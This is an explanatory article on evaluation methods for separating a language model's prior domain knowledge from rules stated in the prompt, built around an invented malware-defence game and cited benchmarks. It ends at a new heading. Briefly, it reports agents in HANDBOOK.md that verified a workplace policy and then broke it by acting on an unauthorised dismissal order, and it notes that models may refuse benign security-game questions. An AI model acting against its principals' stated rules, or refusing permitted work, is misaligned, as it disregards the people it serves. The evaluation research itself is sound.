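# Separating prior domain knowledge from rules given in the prompt when evaluating language models

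## What a test score mixes, and which comparisons pull it apart

Language models are usually tested with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method. The result is usually one number, such as the percentage of tasks the model got right. That number is hard to interpret in specialist fields like cybersecurity. The model was trained on a lot of security writing, and the prompt usually contains instructions for the task, so a right answer can come from either source or from both. To separate the two, the evaluator has to decide which versions of a test to run and which scores to compare.

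*Stored knowledge* is what a model learned in training and can use without being told it in the prompt. Researchers call it parametric knowledge because it is stored in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. *Prompt rules* are the rules, allowed actions and facts that the prompt states for the task. A model also needs general reasoning to get from either of these to an answer, such as keeping track of several conditions at once, following a chain of consequences, or noticing that one rule is an exception to another.

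Some researchers sort whole test sets by where the information needed to answer comes from. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) separates parametric retrieval, where the question plus the model's own knowledge is enough (naming a country's capital), from contextual understanding, where the model has to use the content of a supplied passage (deciding whether it is hate speech). This works for questions as clear as these, but security tasks tend to fit both categories. In *DefenderBench* (2025), a toolkit for testing language models on security work, each task opens with an instruction that explains the task, specifies the response format and defines the available actions. Models get the same instruction regardless of how much they already know about security.

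### Why a high score and a low score are both ambiguous

*Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) studies agents, which are models that act step by step through software tools, and a rule familiar to any system administrator, which is to use no more access than the job requires. The researchers ran 206 tasks with the full prompt and again without the least-privilege wording. The original model's rate of safe success was 61.65% with the wording and 60.92% without it. A model they had trained to follow the rule scored 97.63% in both cases.

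Anyone who saw only the first 97.63%, with the rule sitting there in the prompt, could easily have credited the rule. Its wording contributed nothing measurable, because training had already moved the habit into the parameters. (The researchers took out only the security wording and left the rest of the prompt in place, so the result concerns that one rule and not the instructions as a whole.)

At the other extreme, some benchmarks are very hard to solve without the information in the prompt. For *CL-bench* (2026), domain experts wrote contexts full of new or very obscure material, and GPT-5.1 solved 0.9% of 1,000 sampled tasks without those contexts. In *ICLWorld*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents invented and often counter-intuitive rules for computer and robot tasks, and success fell to at most 8% when they withheld the rule. A high score on tests like these is good evidence that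 the model used the prompt. A benchmark built on ordinary defence practice could lie anywhere between the extremes, and its overall score doesn't show where.

A low score is, if anything, harder to interpret than a high one. The model may lack a fact that the task presupposes, it may not have taken in the rules, or it may have both the fact and the rules but fail to combine them. In *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models into Lightweight Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Tholl, Rivest and colleagues (2026) had a small security-trained model defend a simulated company network, and then rewrote its prompt. With the new prompt, the same model earned roughly 35% more reward. An evaluator who had run only the old prompt and blamed the shortfall on missing knowledge would therefore have been at least partly wrong. But the new prompt both explained the rules and laid out an order in which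 to reason, so we can't tell from the gain which of the two had been lacking.

One remedy is a *comprehension check*, an easy question that shows whether the model has taken in a stated rule. Passing it rules out the explanation that the model missed the rule, but often leaves the failure unexplained. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026) tests whether agents obey a long workplace policy document. In one task, the handbook forbids starting a dismissal without written authorisation from either of two named people, and the day's inbox contains an order to dismiss someone from a vice-president who is not one of the two. Agents that failed such tasks had found and read the handbook, since they quoted from it and cited the sections they claimed to be following. Often they did the verification a rule required and then acted against its outcome. Liu and colleagues measured a similar gap with robots. GPT-6 Astra,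 an OpenAI model, answered 98% of questions about the robot rules correctly but completed only 20% of the same tasks. Some of that failure presumably has nothing to do with rules, since steering a robot arm through camera views is hard even for an agent that knows exactly where the block should go.

An evaluator can test for weak reasoning by keeping the prompt fixed and letting the model think for longer. *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark in which models apply written content policies, compared GPT-5.5 at low and very high reasoning effort. The extra effort changed little when the rules were independent, but it raised one of the benchmark's main scores by 5.5 points when rules depended on each other and by 14.5 points when the whole policy framework was new. A model that improves this much with more thinking was probably limited by its reasoning rather than by missing facts, although the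 extra time also gives it more chance to reread the rules.

### A made-up defence game

The following game is invented for illustration and is far too easy to be a benchmark. Malware has infected one host (a computer on a network), and the model must pick one of five actions to stop the infection from reaching any other host this turn.

| Action | Nonsense name | Standard rule | Changed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
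| isolate | brell | The infection cannot leave this host. | The infection jumps at once to every neighbouring host. |
| patch | tosk | No new infection can enter this host; the present one spreads as before. | Same as standard |
| monitor | mivo | The defender sees what the host does; the infection spreads as before. | Same as standard |
| restore | durn | A reinstall begins and takes three turns; until it ends, the infection spreads as before. | The infection cannot leave this host. |
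| decoy | fipe | A fake host joins the network; the infection spreads as before. | Same as standard |

CybORG is a simulated company network on which researchers train automatic defenders, and the defenders' actions are close to real ones. *Ask the Expert* (2026) describes a scenario with 13 hosts in which the defender can monitor the network, analyse, clean or restore a particular host, or plant decoys on it.

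In the **standard version**, the prompt contains the familiar names and the standard rules, and the right answer is *isolate*. This is also the *default answer*, the one that ordinary domain knowledge suggests without the rules. A model that uses the rules therefore gets the same score as one that ignores them and relies on domain knowledge.

The **no-rules run** uses the same question and the same five names but removes the explanations. The names stay because the model needs options to choose from. Tholl, Rivest and colleagues (2025) ran a very similar test with CybORG in *Large Language Model Integration with Reinforcement Learning to Augment Decision-Making*. Their prompt listed eight actions, including Restore, Patch and Isolate, but deliberately left out the definitions to test what four small security-trained models already knew. On 100 questions in a structured data format, the best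 model scored 45.5 points, with half points for partly right answers.

In a run without the rules, *restore* is a defensible reply to an infected host, and many professionals would give it. The answer key for such a run therefore reflects its author's view of good practice (Tholl and colleagues chose their key by hand), and the score measures the model's agreement with that view.

The **renamed version** keeps the structure, the rules and the correct choice, but replaces the familiar names with nonsense. The prompt says that after *brell* the infection cannot leave the host, so the model should answer *brell*. Stored associations with the word "isolate" no longer help or hurt. Tholl and colleagues renamed the hosts and actions because their model kept favouring hosts with "enterprise" in the name over the more important operational server, despite explicit instructions. Labels like action1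 and host1 stopped this, but the model then favoured whichever hosts came first in the prompt. They were tuning a prompt rather than measuring the effect of the names, but the new bias is a good reason to shuffle the order of the options in every version of a test.

Renaming can also fail without anyone noticing. A model might recognize isolation in the line about *brell* and continue to use all its prior knowledge. A *recognition check* tests whether the model has identified the familiar task behind the renamed one.

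The **changed-rule version** returns to the familiar names but changes two rules: isolating a host now spreads the infection, and restoring it stops the spread. The right answer is therefore *restore*. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) built eleven tasks on this principle in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, including addition in base 9. Only in this version do the wrong answers help identify why a model failed. A model that picks *isolate* has made a *default error*, meaning a wrong answer that matches the default answer, probably because prior knowledge overrode the stated rule or because the model never took in the rule. Picking *monitor* is some other kind of error.

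A usable test would need many networks and situations, with each of the five actions correct about equally often. If every item looked like the one above, a model that always replied *isolate* would get full marks in the standard version and none in the changed-rule version, and neither result would mean much.

### The two-by-two design

The first three versions fill three cells of a two-by-two table. The fourth cell has nonsense names and no rules, and evaluators are tempted to leave it out because nobody can do more than guess the answers. $S$ is the score in a cell. In the subscripts, F means familiar names, N means nonsense names, 1 means the prompt contains the rules, and 0 means it does not.

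| | Rules given | Rules withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar names | $S_{F1}$ (standard version) | $S_{F0}$ (no-rules run) |
| Nonsense names | $S_{N1}$ (renamed version) | $S_{N0}$ (guessing) |

Each cell is one *condition*, a version of the test with everything else held fixed. The changed-rule version is outside the square because its correct answers are different.

The *knowledge advantage* is the score with familiar names minus the score on the renamed version, all else equal:

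$$K_1 = S_{F1} - S_{N1}$$

This difference corresponds to the gap that *SYNTHWORLDS* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) defines between a world of real names and a parallel world of synthetic ones. The same subtraction in the other column, $K_0 = S_{F0} - S_{N0}$, measures how much the familiar names add to the score when the model has no other information to use.

The *rule benefit* is the score with the prompt rules minus the score without them, all else equal. It too comes in two forms, one for each row:

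$$R_F = S_{F1} - S_{F0}, \qquad R_N = S_{N1} - S_{N0}$$

With five options, $S_{N0}$ should be close to one in five. A clearly higher value means that something is leaking the answer, perhaps the order of the options or the wording of the question, and the same leak probably affects the other three scores.

The *interaction* is the difference between the two rule benefits:

$$I = R_F - R_N = (S_{F1} - S_{F0}) - (S_{N1} - S_{N0})$$

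Rearranging the four terms gives $I = K_1 - K_0$, so the interaction is the same whether it is computed from the rows or the columns. It measures how much more (or less) the rules help when the names are familiar. If it is zero, the rules add the same number of points in both rows. If it is negative, prior knowledge and the rules partly replace each other, and the rules help less where the model could already answer correctly without them. If it is positive, the two support each other, as when a model follows a rule about *isolate* more reliably because it has some prior knowledge of what isolating is for.

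With these pieces the ordinary score comes apart exactly:

$$S_{F1} = S_{N0} + K_0 + R_N + I$$

The equation adds the guessing floor, what the names add on their own, what the rules add on their own, and the interaction between the two, $I$. It holds for any four numbers, so its empirical content is all in the size of $I$. There are good reasons to expect that $I$ won't be zero. One is that scores stop at 100%, so if the names alone already give a model a perfect score, the rules can't add anything and $I$ is negative.

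Another reason is that text in the prompt can keep a model from using its stored knowledge. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Cheng and colleagues in which a model that can name a film's director is asked again after an unrelated passage about medieval poetry. Across six models, the models no longer gave the previously correct answer in over 60% of such cases. A page of game rules may well have the same effect. If it does, $K_0$, which is measured without the rules, is a poor guide to how much stored knowledge the model uses when the rules are present.

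Keeping all else equal includes keeping the scoring the same. *SECURE* (Bhusal, Alam and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark on the security of industrial control systems, gave seven models the same statements about newly published software vulnerabilities, once with the official description of the vulnerability and once without it. Without the description, the statements were unanswerable by design, and the desired response was to say so. ChatGPT-4 scored 87.6% with the description and 87.9% without it, while ChatGPT-3.5 scored 78.3% and 8.4%. The first score measures reading and the second measures whether the model admits it can't answer, so subtracting one from the other doesn't show how much the description helped.

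### Matching the quantity to the question

The ordinary score $S_{F1}$ is the right measure of a model's total capability. If the question is whether a model could help an attacker or a defender, it hardly matters whether the help comes from memory or from the instructions. Subtracting the knowledge advantage here would be a mistake, because the knowledge is part of the capability.

A company about to run a model on its own unusual system may have tools with names the model has never seen, or familiar names with local meanings. The ordinary score will then be too high by an unknown amount. The company needs to know how the model performs under new rules, which is measured by $S_{N1}$ if the names are strange and by the changed-rule score if the names are familiar but the behaviour is not. A model can still score well under a single changed rule if its habits happen to match that rule. Liu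 and colleagues wrote three rule versions of every task, with the same goal and starting situation, so that an agent with a fixed habit can satisfy at most one. GPT-6 Astra succeeded under all three on 38% of the computer tasks, half its rate under a single rule. The 38% is the more realistic figure for a company whose rules will change every quarter.

A new training method might teach a model more about the field or make it better at using what the prompt contains. Either would raise $S_{F1}$, so a higher score can't show which happened, but changes in $K$ and $R$ from one model to the other can help. The least-privilege experiment is a partial example. Cutting the full prompt to a single line lowered the original model's score by 3.70 points and the trained model's by 0.24. Training had therefore raised the score and also made the model's behaviour nearly independent of the prompt's wording.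 That independence is useful when an agent should follow a good rule without reminders, but it may be a problem if the rule changes. The experiment didn't test a reversed rule.

Differences between scores are easy to misread without the scores themselves. A model that scores at chance in every condition has a rule benefit of zero, and so does a model that already answers every question correctly without the rules.

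### How far the sources can be separated

Researchers disagree about what such subtractions reveal. Gu and colleagues argue that a test can isolate the contribution of stored facts by using two versions of a task with identical structure, one of which makes the facts useless. The gap in performance then measures how much the facts helped. They add that a test with synthetic names alone would not be enough, since a model could fail it either because the reasoning was too hard or because it lacked the background knowledge it normally relies on. Wu and colleagues are more cautious about treating reasoning and reciting as separate categories. They found that models which did well under the usual rules mostly did well under altered ones too, and concluded that the two can "co-exist in a continuum".

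The two positions conflict less than they seem to. A controlled comparison can show how many points a model lost because the names changed, however it arrived at its answers. That loss does not measure the size of a recalling part or a reasoning part, because the model may not have separate parts for each. A defender who isolates host 7 because it is two steps from the database is recalling and reasoning at the same time, and a model may also combine the two.

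The gap also depends on the task. Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *HERO'S JOURNEY*, wrote text games in which a guardian's class and role determine which weapon defeats it. They ran the games with meaningful names and with nonsense ones, and the choice of names had minimal effect. Stored knowledge could not have helped, because the researchers had invented the link between, say, a ranger and a weapon of size 2. A small knowledge advantage can therefore mean that a model relies little on what it knows, or that its knowledge was irrelevant to the task. The second explanation is much less plausible in the defence game, because the standard rules agree with ordinary practice.

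Renaming also does not remove everything a model knows. Gu and colleagues distinguish facts tied to particular names from general knowledge of a domain, and their renaming is meant to disable only the facts. The nonsense names in the defence game likewise remove the link between the word "isolate" and its usual effect, but a model can still use the idea that an infection spreads from one machine to its neighbours. A model with no notion of infection would probably do worse on the renamed version, so $S_{N1}$ still includes the effect of some stored knowledge and $K_1$ understates the total.

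## Removing the rules, in whole and in part

The no-rules run takes the least work to set up of any comparison in the two-by-two design, because it reuses the questions and the answer key. It is also easy to get wrong, because the evaluator must remove the rules everywhere they appear in the prompt without deleting so much that no question remains.

### Setting up the run

The evaluator should start from the exact text that reaches the model, including whatever the testing software adds. In the defence game, the evaluator has to remove both the explanations of the actions and any general rules about how a turn works, but keep the action names, the description of the network, the fact that a particular host is infected, and the answer format. In security tests, any sentence that presents the task as an authorised exercise is worth keeping, because without it a model may refuse a question about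 malware that it would answer as part of a training game.

Sentences that refer to the removed rules need rewriting. An instruction to answer "using only the rules above" is likely to make the model refuse when the prompt contains no rules. A neutral version might be "Choose the best action from the list, following any rules given, and answer even if you are unsure." The prompt with the rules should use the same sentence, so that the two prompts differ only in the rules.

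Rules can remain in several places after the deletion. For agents, the most likely place is the tool descriptions. The software usually sends a line of explanation with each tool's name, and a line such as "isolate: cuts a host off from the network" states the rule. The evaluator can delete the explanation and keep the name and input format. A worked example that ends in *isolate* also shows what isolating is for. An error message such as "patch rejected, this host is already infected" reveals a rule after the model's first mistake. Using a uniform "action failed" message avoids this.

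Even the questions can reveal information that was deleted from the rest of the prompt. In *Load-Bearing Context*, Majmudar and Filatova (2026) used puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad, which give solvers sentences in an unfamiliar language with their translations and ask them to work out the grammar and translate new sentences. From a puzzle on Pali, an ancient Indian language, they deleted the only example sentence containing *hoti* ("is") and counted two questions as unanswerable. But one of those questions is a Pali sentence containing *hoti*, and the puzzle separately gives the meanings of the sentence's three nouns. A solver can guess that the remaining word means "is" and then use it in the other question. Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.88 on this puzzle both before and after the deletion.

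The evaluator also needs to know what a model would score by guessing. With five options, each correct equally often, that is 20%. If the answers are unbalanced, a better baseline is the share of the most common answer, which is the score a model would get by always choosing it. On 200 items with five balanced options, random guessing will score within about 5.5 points of 20% in 95% of runs, so a no-rules score of 24% is not evidence of prior knowledge. Open-ended answers have no obvious chance level, but the evaluator can estimate one by marking each answer against the key of a different, randomly chosen item, which shows how much credit a generic answer receives.

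*LingGym* (2025), a multiple-choice test built from grammar books of little-known languages, includes a run in which models see only the raw sentence. All of them scored above the 25% chance level, and the larger models scored higher. *LingGym* interprets this as a sign that the models had seen some of the language in training. That is plausible, but the models could also score above chance if the wrong options were easy to spot. An options-only run, with the sentence removed too, separates the two explanations.

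### Reading a high score and a low one

If a model answers an item correctly without the rules, its correct answer with the rules is no evidence that it used them. The evaluator can still count such items towards total capability, but should either exclude them from claims about rule use or change the rule so that the answer the model gave without it becomes wrong.

If an evaluator drops every item that the model answers correctly in a single no-rules run, many items that the model knows nothing about will be lost, because a guesser picks the right one of five options a fifth of the time. It is much safer to drop only the items that the model answers correctly in all three of three runs, with the options in a different order each time, since a guesser does this less than 1% of the time. Some of the remaining items will be ones on which the model was unlucky, so their no-rules score will look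 too low until the evaluator runs them again. The screening also applies only to the model it was run on, because a model that knows more about security will answer more of the remaining items without the rules.

Majmudar and Filatova tested language models on 53 olympiad puzzles with and without the example sentences. The scores are the average share of answers that exactly matched the official key.

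| Model | Full puzzle | Examples removed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.425 | 0.173 | 0.252 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.313 | 0.151 | 0.162 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.730 | 0.270 | 0.460 |

These are high scores for a test in which every answer is supposed to come from the examples. Bean and colleagues had made the same comparison for LINGOLY, their 2024 benchmark of olympiad puzzles, and Majmudar and Filatova say their result is consistent with it. The models may have memorised the published answers. They may also have learned some of the languages in training, since the 53 puzzles include Welsh, Swedish and Turkish. Either way, the affected items can't test whether a model learns from the examples. The distinction matters a great deal when measuring stored knowledge, because a model that has memorised the published solution to a security exercise has much less of it than one that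 has learned why isolating a host works, yet the two can get the same no-rules score.

When GPT-5.4 had the examples, it may have used them to work out answers that it could also have recalled. Dividing 0.173 by 0.425 therefore doesn't show that two-fifths of its success on the full puzzles came from memory.

An evaluator should first rule out more ordinary explanations for low scores, such as missing answers. The olympiad prompt included instructions to rely only on the supplied material and to write "N/A" for any question the model couldn't solve. In the run without examples, GPT-5.4 gave no answer on 10 of the 53 puzzles, Claude on 4 and Gemini on none. The models' scores may therefore differ partly because some models guess more often. Claude gave no answer on 13 puzzles even when it had all the examples. Its score on the full puzzles was 0.313 with those 13 counted as wrong and 0.397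 with them left out. An evaluator should report the score both ways, along with the number of missing answers.

A model can also know the domain but score poorly because the prompt is badly worded. *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (2025) recommends running several paraphrases of a prompt and reporting how much the score varies. Including a few questions in the same format that any competent model can answer without rules also helps. If the model fails those too, the problem is probably the format.

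### What worked examples contribute

A no-rules run removes everything at once, so the evaluator has to remove parts of the prompt separately to find out which ones helped. Researchers have studied worked examples the most closely, and their results are a good reason to avoid drawing strong conclusions from the effect of a deletion.

Suppose a prompt contains sixteen film reviews, each labelled positive or negative, followed by a new review to classify. Deleting the sixteen examples usually lowers the score, but this drop doesn't by itself show that the model had learned from them how reviews map to labels. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) kept the examples but assigned their labels at random. Across 12 models and 26 datasets, this lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points compared with correct labels. The two models they studied most closely still scored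 higher with examples whose labels were always wrong than with no examples.

The examples mostly supplied information about the kind of task. When Min and colleagues replaced the example texts with unrelated sentences, most of the models they tried lost 3 to 16 points. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label itself. The models already had some idea of how to judge a review, and the examples showed them that this was the task and which answers were allowed.

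In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) separated two abilities. *Task recognition* means identifying a familiar task from the examples and applying what the model learned in training. *Task learning* means picking up a new mapping from inputs to labels. They tested models on 16 classification datasets with correct labels, random labels, and abstract labels such as digits, which carry no meaning for the task. With random labels, only task recognition can help, while abstract labels require task learning. Because even "0" had a negative association, they randomly reassigned the digits to labels for every prompt.

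With random labels, accuracy stayed roughly flat as model size and the number of examples increased, and even a GPT-3 model with only 350 million parameters beat the random baseline by about 10 points. With abstract labels, small models did badly, but accuracy rose with model size and the number of examples. Given 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 model did as well with abstract labels as with correct natural ones. Pan and colleagues concede that a model might be mapping the abstract labels back to a concept it already has, which would be an elaborate form of recognition.

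A model that ignores random labels may still be able to learn a rule from examples, because random labels contain no rule to learn. Flipped labels contain a rule that contradicts the model's prior knowledge. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei et al., 2023) reversed the labels in the examples but kept the original answer key, so a model that followed the examples perfectly would score 0%. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with every label flipped, while the original GPT-3 models only fell to about chance. Instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow written instructions, made models less likely to follow the flipped labels. Google's PaLM dropped as low as 31%, while its instruction-tuned version didn't go below chance.

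All of these models date from before 2025, and the results are best read as history. Newer work has repeated parts of them on small open models. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 69.5% across eight tasks with no examples, 79.3% with eight correct ones and 52.8% with eight flipped ones. On one set of film reviews, 52.6% of its answers followed the flipped labels, which is about what a coin toss would give. (The paper's main measure counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped one. It has to be zero, since no answer can do both.)

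*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* reports the opposite, that all its models could learn flipped labels from examples. The disagreement may be largely about what counts as learning. Without examples, the Llama model got 90.4% of those film reviews right, so only about one in ten of its answers matched the reversed labels. Raising that share to half is a big change in behaviour, but it is still no better than guessing on the reversed task.

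In Krishna Kumar's results on a task about duplicate questions, the Llama model scored 40.6% without examples, 78.4% with correct examples and 71.6% with flipped ones, so even wrong examples raised the score by 31 points. The model had presumably misunderstood the task, and almost any set of examples would have corrected this.

Examples can also make a model's answers worse. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, repeated the random-label test on six models of up to 8 billion parameters, and then gave every example the same label. Accuracy on test items with the other label fell to 12% or less, although several of the models had scored 90 to 100% on such tasks with no examples. When eight examples carried a mixture of nonsense labels such as "foo" and "vex", the four models tested assigned those labels 42 to 67% of the probability and the correct answer under 0.2%. These models were trained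 to continue text, without instruction tuning, so a current commercial model would probably do better. Still, if all the worked examples in a defence prompt end in *isolate*, the evaluator may be measuring how readily the model copies them.

### Separating rule text from examples

In classification the rule is only implicit in the examples, but a grammar book states rules explicitly and illustrates them with example sentences. In a 2024 benchmark, *Machine Translation from One Book*, Tanzer and colleagues gave models a grammar of Kalamang, a language absent from the models' training data, and had them translate between Kalamang and English. The results suggested that models could learn to translate by reading the book.

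In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) split the same book into two parts, one with its example sentences and their translations and the other with its grammatical explanations. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash translate 100 test sentences with each part. The scores are in chrF++, which measures how closely a translation overlaps with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

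| In the prompt | Into Kalamang | Into English | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No book | 11.0 | 12.7 | 0 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 | 81,300 |
| Examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 | 18,300 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 | 99,600 |

The examples accounted for most of the improvement, though they made up less than a fifth of the text. For translation into English, adding 81,300 tokens of explanation to the examples lowered the score slightly. For translation into Kalamang, the explanations seemed to add 3.6 points, but Aycock and colleagues found that the scores closely tracked the share of test words that appeared in the prompt. Adding word-by-word glosses to the examples, without any explanations, also closed most of the gap and raised the score to 33.7.

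The explanations alone doubled the score in both directions, but that gain may have had little to do with grammar. A 9,000-token word list scored higher than the explanations in both directions, reaching 29.1 into Kalamang and 27.9 into English. Explanations of a language quote its words, and a model with no other vocabulary can use them to translate. Rule text in a security prompt could help in the same incidental way, by mentioning which hosts and actions exist.

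Gemini 1.5 Flash is now an old model. A later study of Manchu, *Understanding In-Context Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages* (2025), used relevant grammar passages selected by hand instead of a whole book. They still added little beyond a dictionary and example sentences, though some explanations helped with individual sentences. *Reasoning over Grammar* (2026) cites work from 2025 suggesting that finding the right rule is the bottleneck and that models also struggle with complex rules. *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (2026) tests models on made-up formal languages instead of real ones. The models translate using a grammar in the prompt, and their accuracy falls markedly as the grammar and the sentences get longer.

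These results don't show that models ignore written rules. The defence game has five short rules, all relevant to nearly every question, and they are far shorter than the 81,300 tokens of descriptive linguistics. In *ICLWorld*, agents that did not get the invented rule nearly always failed. The same kind of information can also matter for one task and not for another. Aycock and colleagues replaced the explanations with a structured summary of the language's features, such as its word order. Adding this summary to the examples raised accuracy by up to 3 points when models had to tell real Kalamang sentences from scrambled ones.

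Explanations may also matter more when the test questions differ from the examples. *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (2025) conjectures that example sentences are enough when the test sentences resemble them, and that a grammar helps when the test moves to a new subject, such as humanitarian aid. The security equivalent would be a prompt whose worked examples all concern infected laptops. Removing the rule text might not affect scores on further laptop questions but lower them a lot on questions about servers. An evaluator who reports only the average across both would miss the difference.

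### Removing the action list and the feedback

Without a list of actions, the model has to come up with its own. The chance level then falls from 20% to nearly zero, so directly comparing scores with and without the list exaggerates how much the list helped. Someone also has to decide whether "cut the machine off from the network" counts as *isolate*. A cleaner approach is to keep collecting free answers and match them to the list in a second, fixed step, with a category for answers that match nothing. If many answers fall into that category, the list mainly helped by showing the model what the game allows. If the answers match the list but are wrong, the list probably helped the model rule out options.

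Feedback is whatever the environment returns after an action. Some of it describes the new situation (host 4 is now infected too), and without that information the agent faces a different and much harder task. Other feedback explains why an action failed, which reveals rules that were removed from the prompt. The evaluator should remove only this second kind. The evaluator can also score the agent's first action separately, which requires no extra runs. No feedback has arrived at that point, so the first action depends only on the prompt and on stored knowledge. If first actions are poor and later ones improve in the no-rules run, the agent may be learning the rules by trial and error, and its final score is weak evidence of what it knew at the start.

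### From a lower score to a claim about use

In all these runs, a lower score after removing part of the rules is not reliable evidence that the model used that part, nor is an unchanged score reliable evidence that it didn't.

Take the second half first. Two parts of a prompt can contain the same information, so that either will do. The effect of a part $p$ then depends on what else is present. Let $S(p)$ be the score with $p$ as the only part, $S(\varnothing)$ the score with no parts, and $S(\text{all})$ the score with everything. The evaluator can measure

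$$G_{\text{alone}} = S(p) - S(\varnothing), \qquad G_{\text{last}} = S(\text{all}) - S(\text{all without } p)$$

For translation from Kalamang into English, adding the explanations to an empty prompt gives $G_{\text{alone}}$ = 27.5 − 12.7 = 14.8 points, while adding them to the rest of the book gives $G_{\text{last}}$ = 34.4 − 34.7 = −0.3. Both measurements are correct, but someone who made only one of them would conclude that the explanations were either very useful or worthless. With two parts, four runs are enough to compute both gains for each part.

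Parts of the rules can also depend on each other. Suppose one passage in the defence prompt explains the actions, another explains how the infection spreads, and a model needs both to do better than chance. It scores 80% with both passages and 20% with only one. Removing either passage lowers the score by 60 points, so the two losses add up to 120 points, even though the passages together raise the score by only 60.

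Stored knowledge can stand in for a missing part as well. Majmudar and Filatova tried to predict which questions a deletion should damage. Their Question Damage Score counts, for each example sentence $j$, the questions that need a word found in no other example:

$$D_Q(j) = \left|\{q : q \text{ needs a word that appears in example } j \text{ and in no other example}\}\right|$$

In 46 of the 53 puzzles, at least one example was essential in this sense. Deleting the example whose loss did the most damage lowered the average score by about 2 points for GPT-5.4 and Claude and by 7 for Gemini, and only Gemini's drop was statistically significant. The drops are small partly because a deletion may damage only some of a puzzle's questions. If it damages two out of eight, the score can fall by a quarter at most. Evaluators should therefore score the damaged questions separately instead of averaging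 over the whole puzzle.

Majmudar and Filatova also note that their measure only makes sense if the task is self-contained. Where prior knowledge overlaps with the content, a deletion may only make the model remember an answer instead of working it out. This matters for security tests because ordinary defence rules overlap almost completely with prior knowledge. If the evaluator deletes the rule for *isolate*, a good model will supply it from memory and the score will hardly change. Deleting single rules is therefore much more informative in the version with nonsense names.

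A score can also drop for reasons unrelated to the content of the missing part. A shortened prompt may refer to things that are no longer there, or it may look unfinished. Some of the changes are just noise. After one deletion, Gemini's score fell from 1.0 to 0.6 on a puzzle that Gemini, acting as a judge, rated as still solvable. On a Cherokee puzzle, its score rose from 0.7 to 0.9 after the removal of an example it had rated as critical. Majmudar and Filatova find such rises hard to reconcile with deduction from the examples and mention recall from training as one possible cause. But they ran each version of each puzzle once, and an unstable model would also produce swings of this size in both directions. Running the unaltered puzzle several times would show how much of the swing is ordinary variation between runs.

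Repeated runs don't always show whether removing information affects performance. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026) used problems from the 2026 International Linguistics Olympiad and removed the languages' names and background information about them. Over three runs, the combined score of GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 55.8 to 50.2 and that of Claude Opus 4.8 from 60.1 to 57.2, but neither loss was statistically significant. On the problem about Yélî Dnye, a language of Papua New Guinea, six of seven models did worse. Background information that makes little clear difference on average can therefore still matter for one problem, and a test with only a handful of problems provides little evidence about either effect.

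Asking the model which lines it relied on does not avoid these problems. The agents in *HANDBOOK.md* cited the policy sections they were breaking.

### Irrelevant rules and single edits

Two further runs make the inference much stronger. The first replaces the rules with irrelevant ones of the same length. For the defence game, this could be the rules of a warehouse game, with the same number of sentences and the same layout. With $S_{FX}$ as the score under irrelevant rules and familiar names, the rule benefit splits into two differences:

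$$R_F = (S_{F1} - S_{FX}) + (S_{FX} - S_{F0})$$

The first difference is the effect of having the right rules instead of the wrong ones, and the second is the effect of having a page of rules at all. Suppose a model scores 80% with the real rules, 60% with none and 50% with the warehouse rules. The ordinary rule benefit is 20 points, because the content of the rules adds 30 points but the longer prompt lowers the score by 10.

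The medieval-poetry experiment by Cheng and colleagues suggests that this burden can be real. Aycock and colleagues saw something similar with Guarani, which Gemini already knew a little. Gemini's score for translating into Guarani was 26.6 with no book, 22.2 with a whole grammar and 19.3 with the explanations alone. They also checked whether prompt length explained the Kalamang scores and found no relationship, but their regression covered only three versions of the book, so it could hardly have detected one.

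The irrelevant rules must not contain anything that looks like an answer. In Liu's experiment, the models treated the nonsense labels as the set of permitted answers, and a warehouse game with actions called *stack* and *load* could cause the same confusion. The evaluator should check the wrong answers given under this control. If the model tries to apply the warehouse rules to the network, the second difference measures misapplied rules as well as distraction.

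The other control is to edit a single rule so that only certain answers should change. *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* recommends small edits like this, which barely change an item's wording but reverse the correct answer. The edit can introduce an arbitrary number instead of contradicting common sense, since the model can't get that number from prior knowledge.

In a hypothetical longer defence game, the infection needs a known number of turns to reach the database. Restoring a host takes three turns, and the model should restore if that finishes before the infection arrives and isolate otherwise. If the evaluator changes "three turns" to "five turns", the correct answer changes from *restore* to *isolate* only where the infection needs four or five turns. A model that never used the number keeps its old answers and fails on exactly those items. A model that took the edit as a general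 hint against restoring also switches to *isolate* where the infection needs eight turns, and fails there.

The evaluator should list the affected items before the run, then report how often the answer changed correctly where it should have and how often it changed where it should not have. Some answers will change between two runs of the same prompt, so the evaluator must also measure how often that happens to interpret the second rate. If 40 of 50 affected answers switch correctly, against 6 of 150 unaffected ones, the pattern is hard to explain unless the model read the number and used it. Prompt length can't explain it, since both versions have the same number of words, and general confusion would have changed more of the unaffected answers.

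An edit also has to change every part of the prompt that states or illustrates the rule. If the tool description still gives three turns, or a worked example restores a host with four turns to spare, the prompt contains two conflicting rules. Answers that follow the old rule would then be reasonable, but the evaluator would wrongly record them as a failure to read the prompt.

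## Renaming the familiar parts while keeping the structure

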